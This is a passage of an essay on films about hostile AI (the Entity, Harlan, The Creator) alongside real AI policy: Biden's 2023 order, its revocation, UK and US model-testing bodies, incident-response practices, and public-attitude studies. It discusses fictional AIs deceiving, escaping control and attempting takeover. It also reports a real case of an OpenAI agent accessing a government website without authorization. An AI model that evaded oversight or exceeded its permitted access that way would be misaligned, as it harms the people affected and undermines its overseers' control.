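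Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the first film got this part nearly right. In *Mission Impossible: Dead Reckoning Part 1 AI Takeaways*, he argued that people who expect humanity to unite against a hostile AI, as it does under John Connor in the *Terminator* films, should change their minds. The film's governments at first find the Entity useful for spying. They ignore the sinking of the submarine, which should have warned them that the weapon was already out of control. Even when the danger is obvious, nobody suggests that countries work together to destroy it.

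Mowshowitz was scathing about the solution. He saw no reason why an early copy of the Entity's code should be able to stop it after it had rewritten itself and taken over the internet. He hoped the key would fail completely in the sequel. One of his readers defended the film, arguing that an AI that rewrites itself to pursue a goal has a reason to keep that goal, so if the original goal included a condition for shutting down, the latest version might still obey it. Another replied that a system's behavior, its picture of itself and its values can stop matching one another as it changes, so nobody could count on the condition surviving. The second reader has the stronger case, since a system might drop a shutdown condition that got in its way. *The Final Reckoning* avoids the argument by adding the malware and the trap.

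He also partly conceded ("Sort of") that lessons from the film are fictional evidence, but thought it revealing that the writers chose this story and that hardly any viewers noticed the holes in the heroes' plan. That is a fair comment on writers and audiences, but it is little guide to what real governments would do, because the plot depends on them competing.

### One man's judgment

Hunt is almost the only person who wants to destroy the Entity, and the films present this as what qualifies him to decide what happens to it. He disobeys the president and the head of the CIA. Sloane eventually lets him try his plan and lends him an aircraft carrier and a submarine, so he depends on the state for equipment, but he makes the important choice himself. According to LaineyGossip, McQuarrie's thesis as a filmmaker is that "only one man can save the world, and that man is Tom Cruise."

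The choice is hard. According to the BFI's piece on *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, Hunt would gladly destroy the AI and take the internet with it. That would harm hospitals, banks and power companies, which nobody has consulted. Steve Rogers made a similar claim to independence in *Captain America: Civil War*, but that film gave his opponents a serious argument. In *The Final Reckoning*, the officials are mostly ambitious or frightened, and Sloane's best decision is to trust Hunt.

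At the end, Hunt gives Kittridge the ruined module and Grace gives Hunt the drive with the Entity inside. One man now holds the most dangerous object in the world, with no inspection, guard or plan for what happens when he dies. Audiences accept this because seven earlier films have shown them that Hunt can be trusted. A real government would have to find such a person in advance and be able to remove them if it chose badly. The films make a good case that nobody should own the Entity, but they leave it with the hero because they include no institution that could take it.

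### What Bruce Reed said

President Biden watched *Dead Reckoning* at Camp David one weekend in 2023. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, was there and told the Associated Press about it shortly before Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) quotes Reed as saying that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about". Taken literally, this means that the film added to a worry Biden already had. Reed did not connect the film with any part of the order.

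He gave other reasons for Biden's concern in the same interview. Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had heard voice cloning, which can turn three seconds of someone's speech into an invented conversation. He had discussed AI at two meetings of his science advisory council and two of his cabinet. A Nobel Prize-winning physicist told him how AI might help explain the origins of the universe, and another scientist showed him how it could model extreme floods. Biden thought the government had acted too late on social media and told his staff to move faster this time. The last review of the order was planned for 30 minutes but took 70.

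The film is very unlikely to have started work on the order. Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May, and Biden met researchers in San Francisco in June. The film opened in the United States on Wednesday, July 12. On Friday, July 21, the White House announced that it was "currently developing an executive order", in a fact sheet that AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces. Unless Biden had an early copy of the film, he had one weekend to watch it before that announcement, and he may well have seen it later.

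Biden talked about voice cloning when he announced the finished order. In Connecticut Public's *President Biden signs executive order for AI oversight* (2023), he recalls watching a fake of himself and asking, "when the hell did I say that?" He had already heard a machine imitate his own voice, so he hardly needed the Entity's imitation of Benji to understand the problem.

### How the story grew

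Two days after the signing, Hagy and Jones (2023) reported in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order* that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign. They acknowledged that the date of the viewing is unclear and that the order was months in the making. Reed's account contradicts the headline of The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible—Dead Reckoning*, though The A.V. Club acknowledged in the article that the film was not the only cause. ComicBook.com's *Mission: Impossible - Dead Reckoning Made President Joe Biden Afraid of AI* made the strongest claim, that Biden was "inspired to issue such an order after watching" the film.

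All of these articles rely on one sentence from Reed. Other outlets read it more carefully. The Independent wrote that Hollywood "added to" Biden's concern, and Popverse suggested a "slight influence". Mowshowitz, who had good reason to want the story to be true, wrote that the film made Biden "far more worried about AI alignment", a subject Reed had not mentioned. One of his readers called the idea that the film was responsible for the order "my favorite conspiracy theory".

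Some retellings also changed the plot. Military.com's *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023) called the Entity Russian-made, as the first scene suggests, though the film later reveals otherwise. ComicBook.com described the danger in the film as what AI could do if "bad actors" used it. Both versions replace an American weapon that nobody can control with a familiar human enemy, much as Reagan's officials had done after *WarGames*.

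### The order beside the film

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Some of its provisions resemble parts of *Dead Reckoning*.

| In the first film | In the order |
|---|---|
| The Entity deceives people and escapes their control | The models it covers include ones that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation" |
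| It spreads through the world's networks | Companies must report any tests of whether a model could copy or spread itself |
| It gets into financial and defense systems | Agencies must assess AI risks to critical infrastructure, and the Treasury must advise banks on AI-related cybersecurity |
| It imitates Benji's voice | The government must develop ways to label AI-generated content |
| A government builds it in secret as a weapon | The reporting rules apply to companies |

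The first row is the closest match. The order applied its strictest rules to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were helping people without expertise make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control. The Entity would fit the last two. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The reports had to include how they protected the model from theft and how it performed when testers tried to make it misbehave.

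However, researchers had been warning about deception and loss of control for years, so the drafters didn't need a film to suggest these risks. Labeling has a more direct explanation, since the Associated Press reported that false images and sounds led Biden to make it a priority. The film and the demonstrations showed Biden the same danger, so a rule against that danger isn't evidence of which one persuaded him.

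The order's nuclear provisions fit the films poorly. They directed the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether an AI's output could create nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The concern was mainly that AI could help people obtain weapons, whereas the Entity takes over existing ones. Biden had also seen only the first film, and the Entity seizes the arsenals in the second, which came out after he left office.

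Much of the rest of the order has no counterpart in either film, including its provisions on discrimination in hiring and housing, surveillance at work, privacy, competition between companies, and attracting skilled immigrants. Labor and civil rights groups had pressed the White House to address such harms. The order would also have done little about the Entity, because its reporting rules did not cover a weapon that an intelligence agency was building in secret, which a policy based on the plot of *Dead Reckoning* would have addressed first.

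### What the anecdote can support

Reed's account is good evidence that Biden saw the film and that it gave him more to worry about. Reed was in the room and spoke within months, while the story of Reagan's question about *WarGames* comes mostly from research done decades later. But Reed may have been half joking. He was also an official promoting a long, technical order, and a story about Tom Cruise was bound to get it more attention.

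Showing that the film affected the order would require evidence of a change after Biden watched it, such as a new clause in a draft, a question he put to an adviser, or a drafter's recollection of being told to deal with something like the Entity. The *WarGames* story has evidence of this kind, but none has emerged for Biden. The meetings, the July announcement and the pressure from outside groups are enough to explain why he signed an order on AI that year, and he would almost certainly have signed one without seeing the film.

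A vivid film could have a smaller effect, such as helping to prompt an already worried president to read a briefing more closely or extend a meeting. That effect would leave no trace in the documents, so the evidence can neither establish it nor rule it out.

### Revocation

The order lasted less than fifteen months. Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, in the Trump administration's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It was 59th on a list of 78 Biden measures. The introduction to the list criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate rules but does not mention AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) described the revocation as a campaign promise. According to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025),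 the revocation immediately ended the requirement that leading developers share safety test results with the government.

Biden's order was easy to undo because it rested on the president's authority alone. If a film influences policy only through one president's thinking, the next president can remove the result with a signature. By contrast, the hacking law that Congress began to write after watching clips from *WarGames* is still in force.

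Three days later, Trump signed a further order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told officials to identify anything done under Biden's order that conflicted with that goal, so that agencies could suspend, revise or cancel it. Biden had also wanted the United States to lead in AI, though his order promised to promote safety principles with other countries, "including our competitors". Neither president proposed that governments give up the race to own the most powerful systems, which is Hunt's aim in both films.

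## Atlas and the permanent agency for fighting AI, 2023–2026

*Atlas*, which Netflix released in May 2024, takes place in a world where fighting AI has been a government job for 28 years. The International Coalition of Nations (ICN) formed to put down a robot uprising and still hunts the uprising's leader. It is a counter-AI agency, a body whose standing task is to find, test, contain or fight dangerous AI. The Impossible Missions Force, by comparison, treats the Entity as one more emergency, and the Sokovia Accords deal with superheroes rather than AI.

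### Harlan and the expedition

The scientist Val Shepherd builds Harlan, a humanlike robot, to protect humanity. Her young daughter, Atlas, comes to regard it as a brother and links her mind to it without limits. According to *Inside the Explosive Ending of Atlas* (DiLillo, 2024), this connection lets Harlan override its programming. It kills Val, frees other robots and in 2043 leads them in a war in which 3 million people die. The ICN eventually drives it off Earth.

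By 2071 Atlas Shepherd is an ICN analyst who has studied Harlan for decades. After the ICN captures Casca, one of Harlan's soldiers, Shepherd gets it to reveal that Harlan is hiding on a planet in the Andromeda Galaxy. The ICN sends an expedition to capture him, and Shepherd talks her way onto it over the objections of its commander, Colonel Banks. Banks's troops fight in huge armored suits, each with its own AI.

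Harlan's drones attack the ship before the troops can land. Shepherd drops to the planet in a suit and finds the soldiers dead at their meeting point. With the help of the suit's AI, Smith, she reaches Harlan's base and plants a beacon to guide a long-range strike. Harlan then hacks Smith and takes Shepherd prisoner.

Harlan wanted the expedition to come. It plans to send the ICN's ship back to Earth loaded with its own bombs, using security codes extracted from Shepherd to get past the planet's defenses. The bombs would burn the atmosphere and kill most of humanity, and a few chosen survivors would start again under AI guidance. Banks, also a prisoner, gives Shepherd a device that lets her reactivate Smith. He dies helping them break out, and Shepherd and Smith destroy the ship and then Harlan.

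Like VIKI in *I, Robot*, Harlan decides that protecting people means taking control away from them. VIKI can do this without breaking its laws, but Harlan rebels only after a safeguard fails. *Atlas* therefore gives the disaster two causes, a badly generalized goal and a failed safeguard, and doesn't explore how much each one matters. If the safeguard had held, Harlan might have reached the same conclusion but been unable to act on it.

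The ICN's mission also supplies nearly everything Harlan needs. Without it, Harlan would have had no ship, bombs or codes. The film attributes this to Harlan's cunning, and it ends with Shepherd joining the troops rather than with an inquiry into the mission.

### Forced trust in Smith

Shepherd trusts nobody and wants nothing to do with AI. In a scene that KQED quotes, the suit's AI names itself Smith because "names create an emotional reaction", and she replies that it is a computer program. Smith keeps telling her how poor her chances are and gradually learns sarcasm. It also urges her to use a neural link, which would combine her analysis with its data and give her better control of the suit. She resists because such a link freed Harlan, but she then accepts a limited connection and, in the last battle, a complete one.

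Director Brad Peyton told Netflix Tudum that the film is about how hard it is to trust people (*In Atlas, Jennifer Lopez Suits Up for Space*, 2024). Jennifer Lopez, who plays Shepherd, called it a story of friendship. If the film is about trust and friendship, Shepherd's change of heart makes sense, because Smith has been honest with her and she has shut everyone out since childhood.

The story is much weaker as a lesson about AI. Shepherd accepts the link because her suit is running out of power on a hostile planet and she will probably die otherwise. She has no way to check what Smith will do with access to her mind. The last time she opened her mind to a friendly AI, Harlan, it started a war. The main evidence that Smith is different is that it is likable and helpful, but Harlan must once have seemed so too. Smith's good character also doesn't stop Harlan from hacking it.

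The film scholar Paula Murphy, in RTÉ's *Why do so many films show AI going rogue*, finds the enthusiastic portrayal of merging people with AI in *Atlas* unsettling. She suggests that people's practical and emotional ties to AI may be a far greater threat than a single rogue machine, because they are harder to capture or destroy. An agency like the ICN, which spends decades pursuing one fugitive, would not be equipped to deal with these ties.

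### Viewers, critics and Geoffrey Hinton

Netflix counted 28.2 million views of *Atlas* in its first three days and about 60 million by June 5. The film entered the service's top ten in 93 countries and reached first place in 71. Netflix calculates views by dividing the hours watched by the running time, so they aren't a count of people. The measurement company Samba TV estimated that 1.9 million American households watched the film in its first four days (TheWrap, 2024).

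Critics were much less enthusiastic. Only 17% of the 110 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes were favorable, and several reviewers objected that the film was too friendly to AI. The A.V. Club called it "AI propaganda" and said it should have rejected the technology instead of preaching coexistence. Paste's reviewer saw it as a defense of the invasive technology that chief executives dream of. In the South China Morning Post, Marsh gave it two stars out of five and suggested the tagline "How I learned to stop worrying and love AI". Several reviews mentioned AI's threat to creative work or the previous year's strikes by Hollywood writers and actors, which were partly over AI.

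Propaganda is too strong a word for a film in which a robot nearly burns off the atmosphere. According to Khaleej Times, Lopez said at the premiere that it shows how AI could go "incredibly wrong" and also "really right", which is a fairer description. But The A.V. Club reasonably regrets that Shepherd never argues seriously with Smith about whether she should trust it. Her objections come mostly from trauma, so the film can have her overcome them without answering them.

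The opening of *Atlas* uses a clip from a real television interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has warned that AI could escape human control. In it, he asks how people would keep control of things more intelligent than themselves, and recalls Asimov's rule that a robot should not harm people. In *The movie Atlas begs the question*, the science journalist Nicola Jones (2024) reports writing to Hinton to ask whether he had approved the clip's use. He replied, "they did not ask me. Its a silly movie."

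The clip gives the story some scientific authority, but Hinton is asking whether people can control such a machine if they build it. In *Atlas*, the response is mostly military and comes after people have lost control.

### An army without a regulator

The ICN treats AI as a security threat, much as governments treat terrorism. Netflix describes Shepherd as a counter-terrorism analyst and Harlan as the first AI terrorist. Intelligence comes from a captured fighter, a general brings the mission to Shepherd, and a colonel leads the raid. This setup helps the screenwriters because the audience already knows how such organizations work, the enemy is an identifiable individual, and the agency can win by catching him.

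The film is right that one victory might not be enough. Harlan survives its defeat, and 28 years later the ICN still has somebody who knows how Harlan thinks. An international body also makes sense, because a machine that can burn the atmosphere threatens every country. In *The Final Reckoning*, governments instead compete for the Entity until it is nearly too late.

But calling Harlan a terrorist makes it easy to forget that it is also a product. Real counter-terrorism includes some prevention, such as controls on explosives, while *Atlas* shows almost nothing except pursuit. Shepherd is an expert on one opponent, so her knowledge would be of limited use against a different system with a different goal. Interrogating a prisoner works only if the prisoner knows what the agency needs to learn and can be tricked into saying it.

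The film includes little about who builds AI in 2071. Shepherd's home has AI that shows her the news, plays chess with her and makes coffee, and the ICN puts AI into heavily armed suits. After 3 million deaths, somebody must have decided which systems people could keep, who could sell them and what tests they had to pass. These decisions would have been among the hardest in that world's history, but the film leaves them out. Soldiers now use much the same kind of link that freed Harlan, and nobody explains what has made it safe.

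The years before the disaster matter even more, but the film shows them mainly as a family tragedy, in which Val neglects her daughter's feelings and the child makes a terrible mistake. It does not address why a child could remove the restraints on a powerful robot, whether anyone outside the laboratory had tested it, or how other robots came to be so easy to free. *Atlas* comes closest to an investigation at the end, when officials expect to spend years analyzing Harlan's processor.

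Jones also noticed that the film gives ambition only to the machine. She was less worried about AI developing its own agenda than about people using persuasive AI for their own ends, such as swinging an election. She proposed that chatbots and robots carry disclaimers stating who paid for their programming, what political beliefs they hold and how often they get facts wrong. This would be a job for a regulator, and the film gives no sign that the ICN has one.

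### Blade Runner and Section 9

Older films had already shown governments using specialists to hunt artificial beings. In *Blade Runner* (1982), the Tyrell Corporation manufactures replicants, artificial people who work in space colonies. After a replicant mutiny, the authorities ban them from Earth, and special police called blade runners kill any who return. One blade runner, Rick Deckard, pursues a group that has come back to make Tyrell extend their lives, which their designers limited to four years in case they developed emotions of their own.

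The police identify replicants with a test that measures emotional reactions to questions. Deckard's chief sends him to the company to see whether the test works on the newest model. He tries it on Rachael, who doesn't know she is a replicant, and needs more than a hundred questions where twenty or thirty are usually enough. This scene is closer to real AI testing than anything in *Atlas*, because a public official checks whether a test still works on a company's latest product. The result is worrying, but Deckard has no power over the company and leaves to hunt the fugitives.

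In the Japanese animated film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), the job of fighting an AI falls to Section 9, a secret government unit that deals with computer crime and terrorism. Its officers hunt a hacker called the Puppet Master and discover that the hacker is a program. Another government agency, Section 6, made it for espionage and manipulation, and it became self-aware. The program asks for political asylum, while Section 6 tries to get it back and hide its origin. At the end, Section 9's leading officer, Motoko Kusanagi, merges her mind with it.

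Murphy connects that ending with *Atlas*, which also presents a merger of human and machine as an improvement. Section 9 differs from the ICN, however, because it has a rival within the government and can expose what that agency has done. The ICN appears to have no rival, and nobody outside it who could find out whether its own machines are dangerous.

### The war in The Creator

In Gareth Edwards's *The Creator* (2023), the American campaign against AI is the main danger. A nuclear explosion destroys Los Angeles in 2055, and the United States blames an AI its government built. Western countries ban AI, while a region called New Asia continues to develop it and treats robots as equals. The US military pursues the unknown designer of New Asia's AI with soldiers and NOMAD, a space station that can bomb any target on the ground.

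Joshua Taylor, a former undercover soldier, goes back to New Asia in 2070 to find a weapon that could destroy NOMAD. The weapon turns out to be Alphie, a robot that looks like a little girl and can control machines remotely. He is supposed to hand her over, but he protects her, and together they bring down the station. He dies in the explosion, and the robots of New Asia celebrate.

*The Creator* leads the audience to side with the machines by showing robots living as Buddhist monks, American forces attacking villages, and a supposed weapon that is a frightened child. In BFI's *Gareth Edwards on his futuristic AI war film The Creator*, Edwards said that from the robots' point of view people are enslaving them, and that he meant the story as an allegory of oppression. He compared the conflict to two trains heading for each other, with both sides having good reasons not to stop. The finished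 film is less even-handed than that, since only the American side has a bombing platform in orbit.

Harun, a robot soldier, tells Taylor that human error caused the explosion in Los Angeles and that the government blamed AI. If he is right, the war is based on a false accusation. But Harun is fighting for the accused side, and the film shows no independent inquiry into the explosion. Viewers probably believe him because the robots have behaved well since, but that is weak evidence about what a different system did fifteen years earlier.

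*The Creator* identifies a risk that *Atlas* ignores. An organization that exists to fight AI has a reason to keep believing that AI is the enemy, and its officers may have lost relatives, like Colonel Howell, who leads Taylor's mission. Edwards told Fandom that NOMAD looks like protection from one side and very different from the other. A permanent counter-AI agency would need outsiders to check its evidence and its use of force.

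Edwards told Den of Geek in *The Creator Wants Us to Consider a Happier Future With AI* (2023) that studio executives who read an early draft couldn't understand why anyone would ban such a useful technology. He worked hard on the opening to explain the ban. By the time the film was released, he felt that audiences arrived hating AI and watched "with their arms crossed". This was his impression while promoting the film, but it fits with the growing public concern about AI that year.

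Edwards also doubted that a sentient machine smarter than people would hate its creators. Edwards may be right, but this doesn't answer researchers who worry that it would be indifferent to people.

### What real bodies do in late 2026

The leading government bodies that deal with dangerous AI mainly test models and report what they find. Britain established what is now the AI Security Institute, part of its science ministry, in November 2023. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million. *Atlas* had finished filming a year before the institute was established and came out six months after, so neither was a model for the other, and there is no evidence that any other film led to the institute's creation.

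The institute typically obtains a model, often before its release, and sets it difficult tasks under controlled conditions. One recent test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company with secret research. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in just over five hours without human help. Like Deckard, the institute's staff had learned that a new product was too advanced for their test. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the model ran without the safeguards that normally stop it from helping attackers. The institute published the result on December 1 and said the model could probably do more than the test had shown.

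The institute's power is very limited. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities but point out that it cannot legally force a company to share a model. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access beforehand. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Politico reported later that month that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British testers until American officials had examined them.

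The British AI minister said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that by October 12 the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He admitted that a country which relies on someone else's technology can't be sure such access will last. Unlike the ICN, which can send troops to another galaxy, the British institute needs permission from an American company, and perhaps from the American government, to examine a model. The AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers.

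The American counterpart was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until autumn 2026. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Despite the new name, its work is not limited to superintelligence as researchers define it. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the successor to the civilian bureau that Congress preferred to the NSA in the dispute after *WarGames*.

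CAISI also relies on agreements with companies. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, MeriTalk reported. The new agreements cover tests before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) adds that developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Testers can then see what a model can do when its usual safeguards don't limit it.

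CAISSI and the company Scale AI developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. This work is very far from an action film. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models on the questions. The models usually answered even those they identified as potentially dangerous.

CAISSI is also less permanent than the ICN. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By November the center had $10 million a year, no permanent director and no recent public reports on its tests of models, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said that the White House had asked the center's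 staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politicians could alter or suppress findings, while others thought the center might gain money and influence. Outsiders can't tell who is right if the center's reports stay secret.

Private evaluators have begun to work inside AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. It can require narrow cuts to their reports but can't veto them. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November.

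These evaluators can see much more than an outsider who receives a finished model, but they have that access because the companies invited them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (September 2026) argues that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. This overlooks the government testers, but the objection applies to METR's new role, however honest its staff are.

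The American body that sounds most like the ICN is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its tasks are to coordinate federal policy and to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that it isn't a conventional regulator. The announcement doesn't give it troops or the job of catching a rogue machine.

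The work closest to the ICN's is incident response. CAISSI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have issued ten practices for when an AI agent acts without instructions and undermines its operator's controls during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, developers should watch for unexpected activity, stop it, confirm that the agent is contained before it resumes work, and notify the government. All ten practices are voluntary, and they leave containment to the developer rather than an outside force.

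Britain is preparing procedures for AI incidents that affect the public. In The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Britain's AI minister cited a case from earlier in 2026 in which an OpenAI agent accessed information on an Australian government website without authorization. The procedures would cover containing such an agent and supporting the people it affects.

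## What viewers do with these films now that they use AI, 2025–2026

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest about AI and robots. They spoke to 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and to the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025, when many students had used it or a similar tool. The students were aged 19 to 23. None studied a technical subject or worked in IT, and only 15 said they liked science fiction.

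Earlier surveys had mostly asked people what AI made them think of, or how much they feared or supported it. Vicsek and Pinter asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good long-term future involving AI and robots, regardless of how likely either was. In another part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen. Asking both questions matters because somebody can describe a war against robots in detail without believing it will happen.

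### Film titles as shorthand

Students easily described bad futures, including uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing useful left to do, and many of them named a film. For many, *The Terminator* was the first image that came to mind, while others mentioned *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*. About a third used a title as shorthand without explaining what they meant by it. Asked about a bad distant future, one student answered, "Like the Matrix!" Yudkowsky had complained in 2007 that such a title packs many claims into one name. The students did use titles this way, but usually to illustrate an idea rather than to make a prediction.

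Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without being asked about it, a far higher share than in Brewer and colleagues' 2020 American survey. Much of the difference probably comes from the method, because the Hungarian students talked for at least half an hour and had to invent a disaster. People may rarely think of these films when they hear the word "AI" but still turn to them when asked about the worst case.

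Some students knew the plots without having seen the films. One told the interviewer, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Another didn't watch science fiction but had picked up the idea of a machine takeover from other people and from internet jokes. Researchers who measure science-fiction exposure by asking what people have watched may therefore give a score of zero to someone who knows the story as well as a fan does.

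Of the eight students who said science fiction had not influenced them, seven mentioned it unprompted. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people who deny its influence may still draw on it. The students may also have been right, because a person can use a film as an example without having got their opinion from it.

### Milder versions of the same problems

Only two students considered science fiction highly realistic, and only six dismissed it as entirely unrealistic. Most thought that films exaggerate a real problem. Several said, much as Bostrom had in 2002, that films do this because they need conflict to attract an audience. They rejected the idea of a robot uprising but often still worried about smaller problems, such as depending too much on machines or losing control of them.

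The interviewees also typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years in the future. Vicsek and Pinter worry that this lets people accept a danger in principle without feeling any need to act. AI's rapid progress since the interviews makes such a long delay hard to defend.

A few students found the films' pessimism so excessive that they became more favorable to AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. The researchers also worry, as others have before them, that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film plot.

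### The imagination gap

The good futures students imagined were much vaguer. Students hoped that AI would cure diseases, improve schools or take over dangerous jobs, but most could say little about what life would then be like. They mainly imagined an easier life, with robots that cook, clean and wash the dishes in a house that obeys spoken commands. Across the 60 interviews, Vicsek and Pinter found only a few references to hopeful science fiction, namely *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. Some students based their good futures on the pleasant opening of a film, before the machine causes trouble.

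People can imagine bad futures with AI in more detail than good ones, which Vicsek and Pinter call the "AI futures imagination gap". They attribute it to popular culture, especially science fiction, which supplies ready-made plots for the bad futures. The bad futures also involved bigger changes, with society collapsing or ruled by machines, while the good ones were mostly much like the present, with better appliances.

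A student who doesn't fear AI and expects it to turn out well may still be unable to describe a good outcome. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Some of those who said the good future was easier explained that they wanted it to happen or thought it more likely, but neither reason makes it easier to describe.

The interviews are better evidence that the gap exists than that films cause it. People may find trouble easier to describe than contentment, whatever the subject. One student made a similar point, that a future in which everyone is happy has less potential for drama. Vicsek and Pinter did not ask the same students about a technology with few famous disaster films, or interview people who had grown up without Hollywood, either of which would help test this explanation.

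Vicsek and Pinter believe the gap has political consequences, because people who can only describe what they fear will spend their effort preventing harm and leave others to decide what AI should be for. Their main remedy is backcasting, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and works backward to the steps that would lead to it. They also mention a Future of Life Institute contest for stories set in a plausible, good 2045. Both exercises mostly reach people who are already interested, and Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge that the results would have to spread well beyond expert workshops.

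Their recommendation differs from that of Chubb and colleagues, whose experts wanted more stories about ordinary uses of AI, such as household chores. The Budapest students already had plenty of those. They had trouble imagining a better society, and more stories about household uses would not have helped them do so.

### What changed after ChatGPT

In the first round of interviews, students knew about AI mostly secondhand. Several said they had used only assistants such as Siri, which they didn't consider real AI, and science fiction was often their main source for thinking about the future. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Students in the first round often assumed that machines would not match human creativity for a long time, if ever. That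 assumption had largely disappeared by the second round, and some students worried that AI was already taking over artistic work.

Some students thought fluent chatbots made the films seem more plausible, while others thought using a chatbot showed how exaggerated the films were. Many still found it hard to imagine the future in any detail.

King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to take orders from either a human manager or an algorithm. Working for the algorithm affected people's job satisfaction and performance, but weeks later it had not changed their views on using AI in policing, welfare or education, whether or not they had liked working for it. Expert commentary on AI's effects on society did change their views, and the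 change was still there days later. People may therefore stop talking about the Terminator once they use AI every day without changing their minds about how governments should use it.

The Budapest comparison used different students in each round, so it didn't track anyone's opinion over time, and much besides ChatGPT happened in the three years between rounds. The sample was small, young, educated and from one city, so the proportions can't be applied to Hungarians in general, let alone to other countries. Vicsek and Pinter note that none of the students mentioned Hungarian science fiction, which suggests they were drawing on much the same films as Americans do.

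### The Entity and a mental-health app

People may also bring up a film when judging something unrelated to its plot. For *The Acceptability of AI-Driven Resource Signposting to Young People*, Cliffe, Biddle and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 users, aged 16 to 23, of Tellmi, a British app on which young people support one another anonymously. The interviewees tried a prototype that appeared to use AI to suggest articles, websites and other help related to a post, though the researchers had chosen the suggestions in advance.

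One participant said, "I have mixed feelings about AI probably because I saw the Mission Impossible movie." The participant then described the Entity, and thought AI could do a lot of good as well as a lot of damage. The interviews ran from June to August 2023, and *Dead Reckoning* came out that July, so the film was probably fresh in the participant's memory.

Despite these mixed feelings, all 12 participants liked the idea of AI suggesting resources. Another participant said that AI was frightening in general but that this task was "not so complex". The worst result participants could think of was a link to help with the wrong problem. The Entity affected how one person talked about AI as a whole, but it didn't lead that person to reject a particular tool with an obvious purpose and a small downside. One remark from one interview can't show how common this is, but it suggests that researchers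 could get different answers about a film's influence depending on whether they ask about "AI" or a specific product.

### Fans of technologies that don't exist yet

In February 2024, researchers surveyed 1,015 American adults to examine whether frequent viewers of science fiction are the most hostile to technology, as they should be if frightening films simply made people dislike it. They asked about two speculative technologies, mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) and terraforming (making another planet habitable). They also asked how often respondents watched science fiction, on a four-step scale from less than a few times a month to nearly every day.

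Frequent viewers were more supportive of both technologies. After adjusting for age, income, politics and other background factors, the researchers found that each step up the viewing scale went with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading and 0.16 points more for terraforming, on a scale from 0 to 4. Across the whole viewing scale, the difference for mind uploading is nearly a full point. This is surprising because some of the best-known stories about mind uploading are grim. In the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas", for example, a man keeps uploaded minds as imprisoned servants. Even a grim story may make a technology look possible and interesting.

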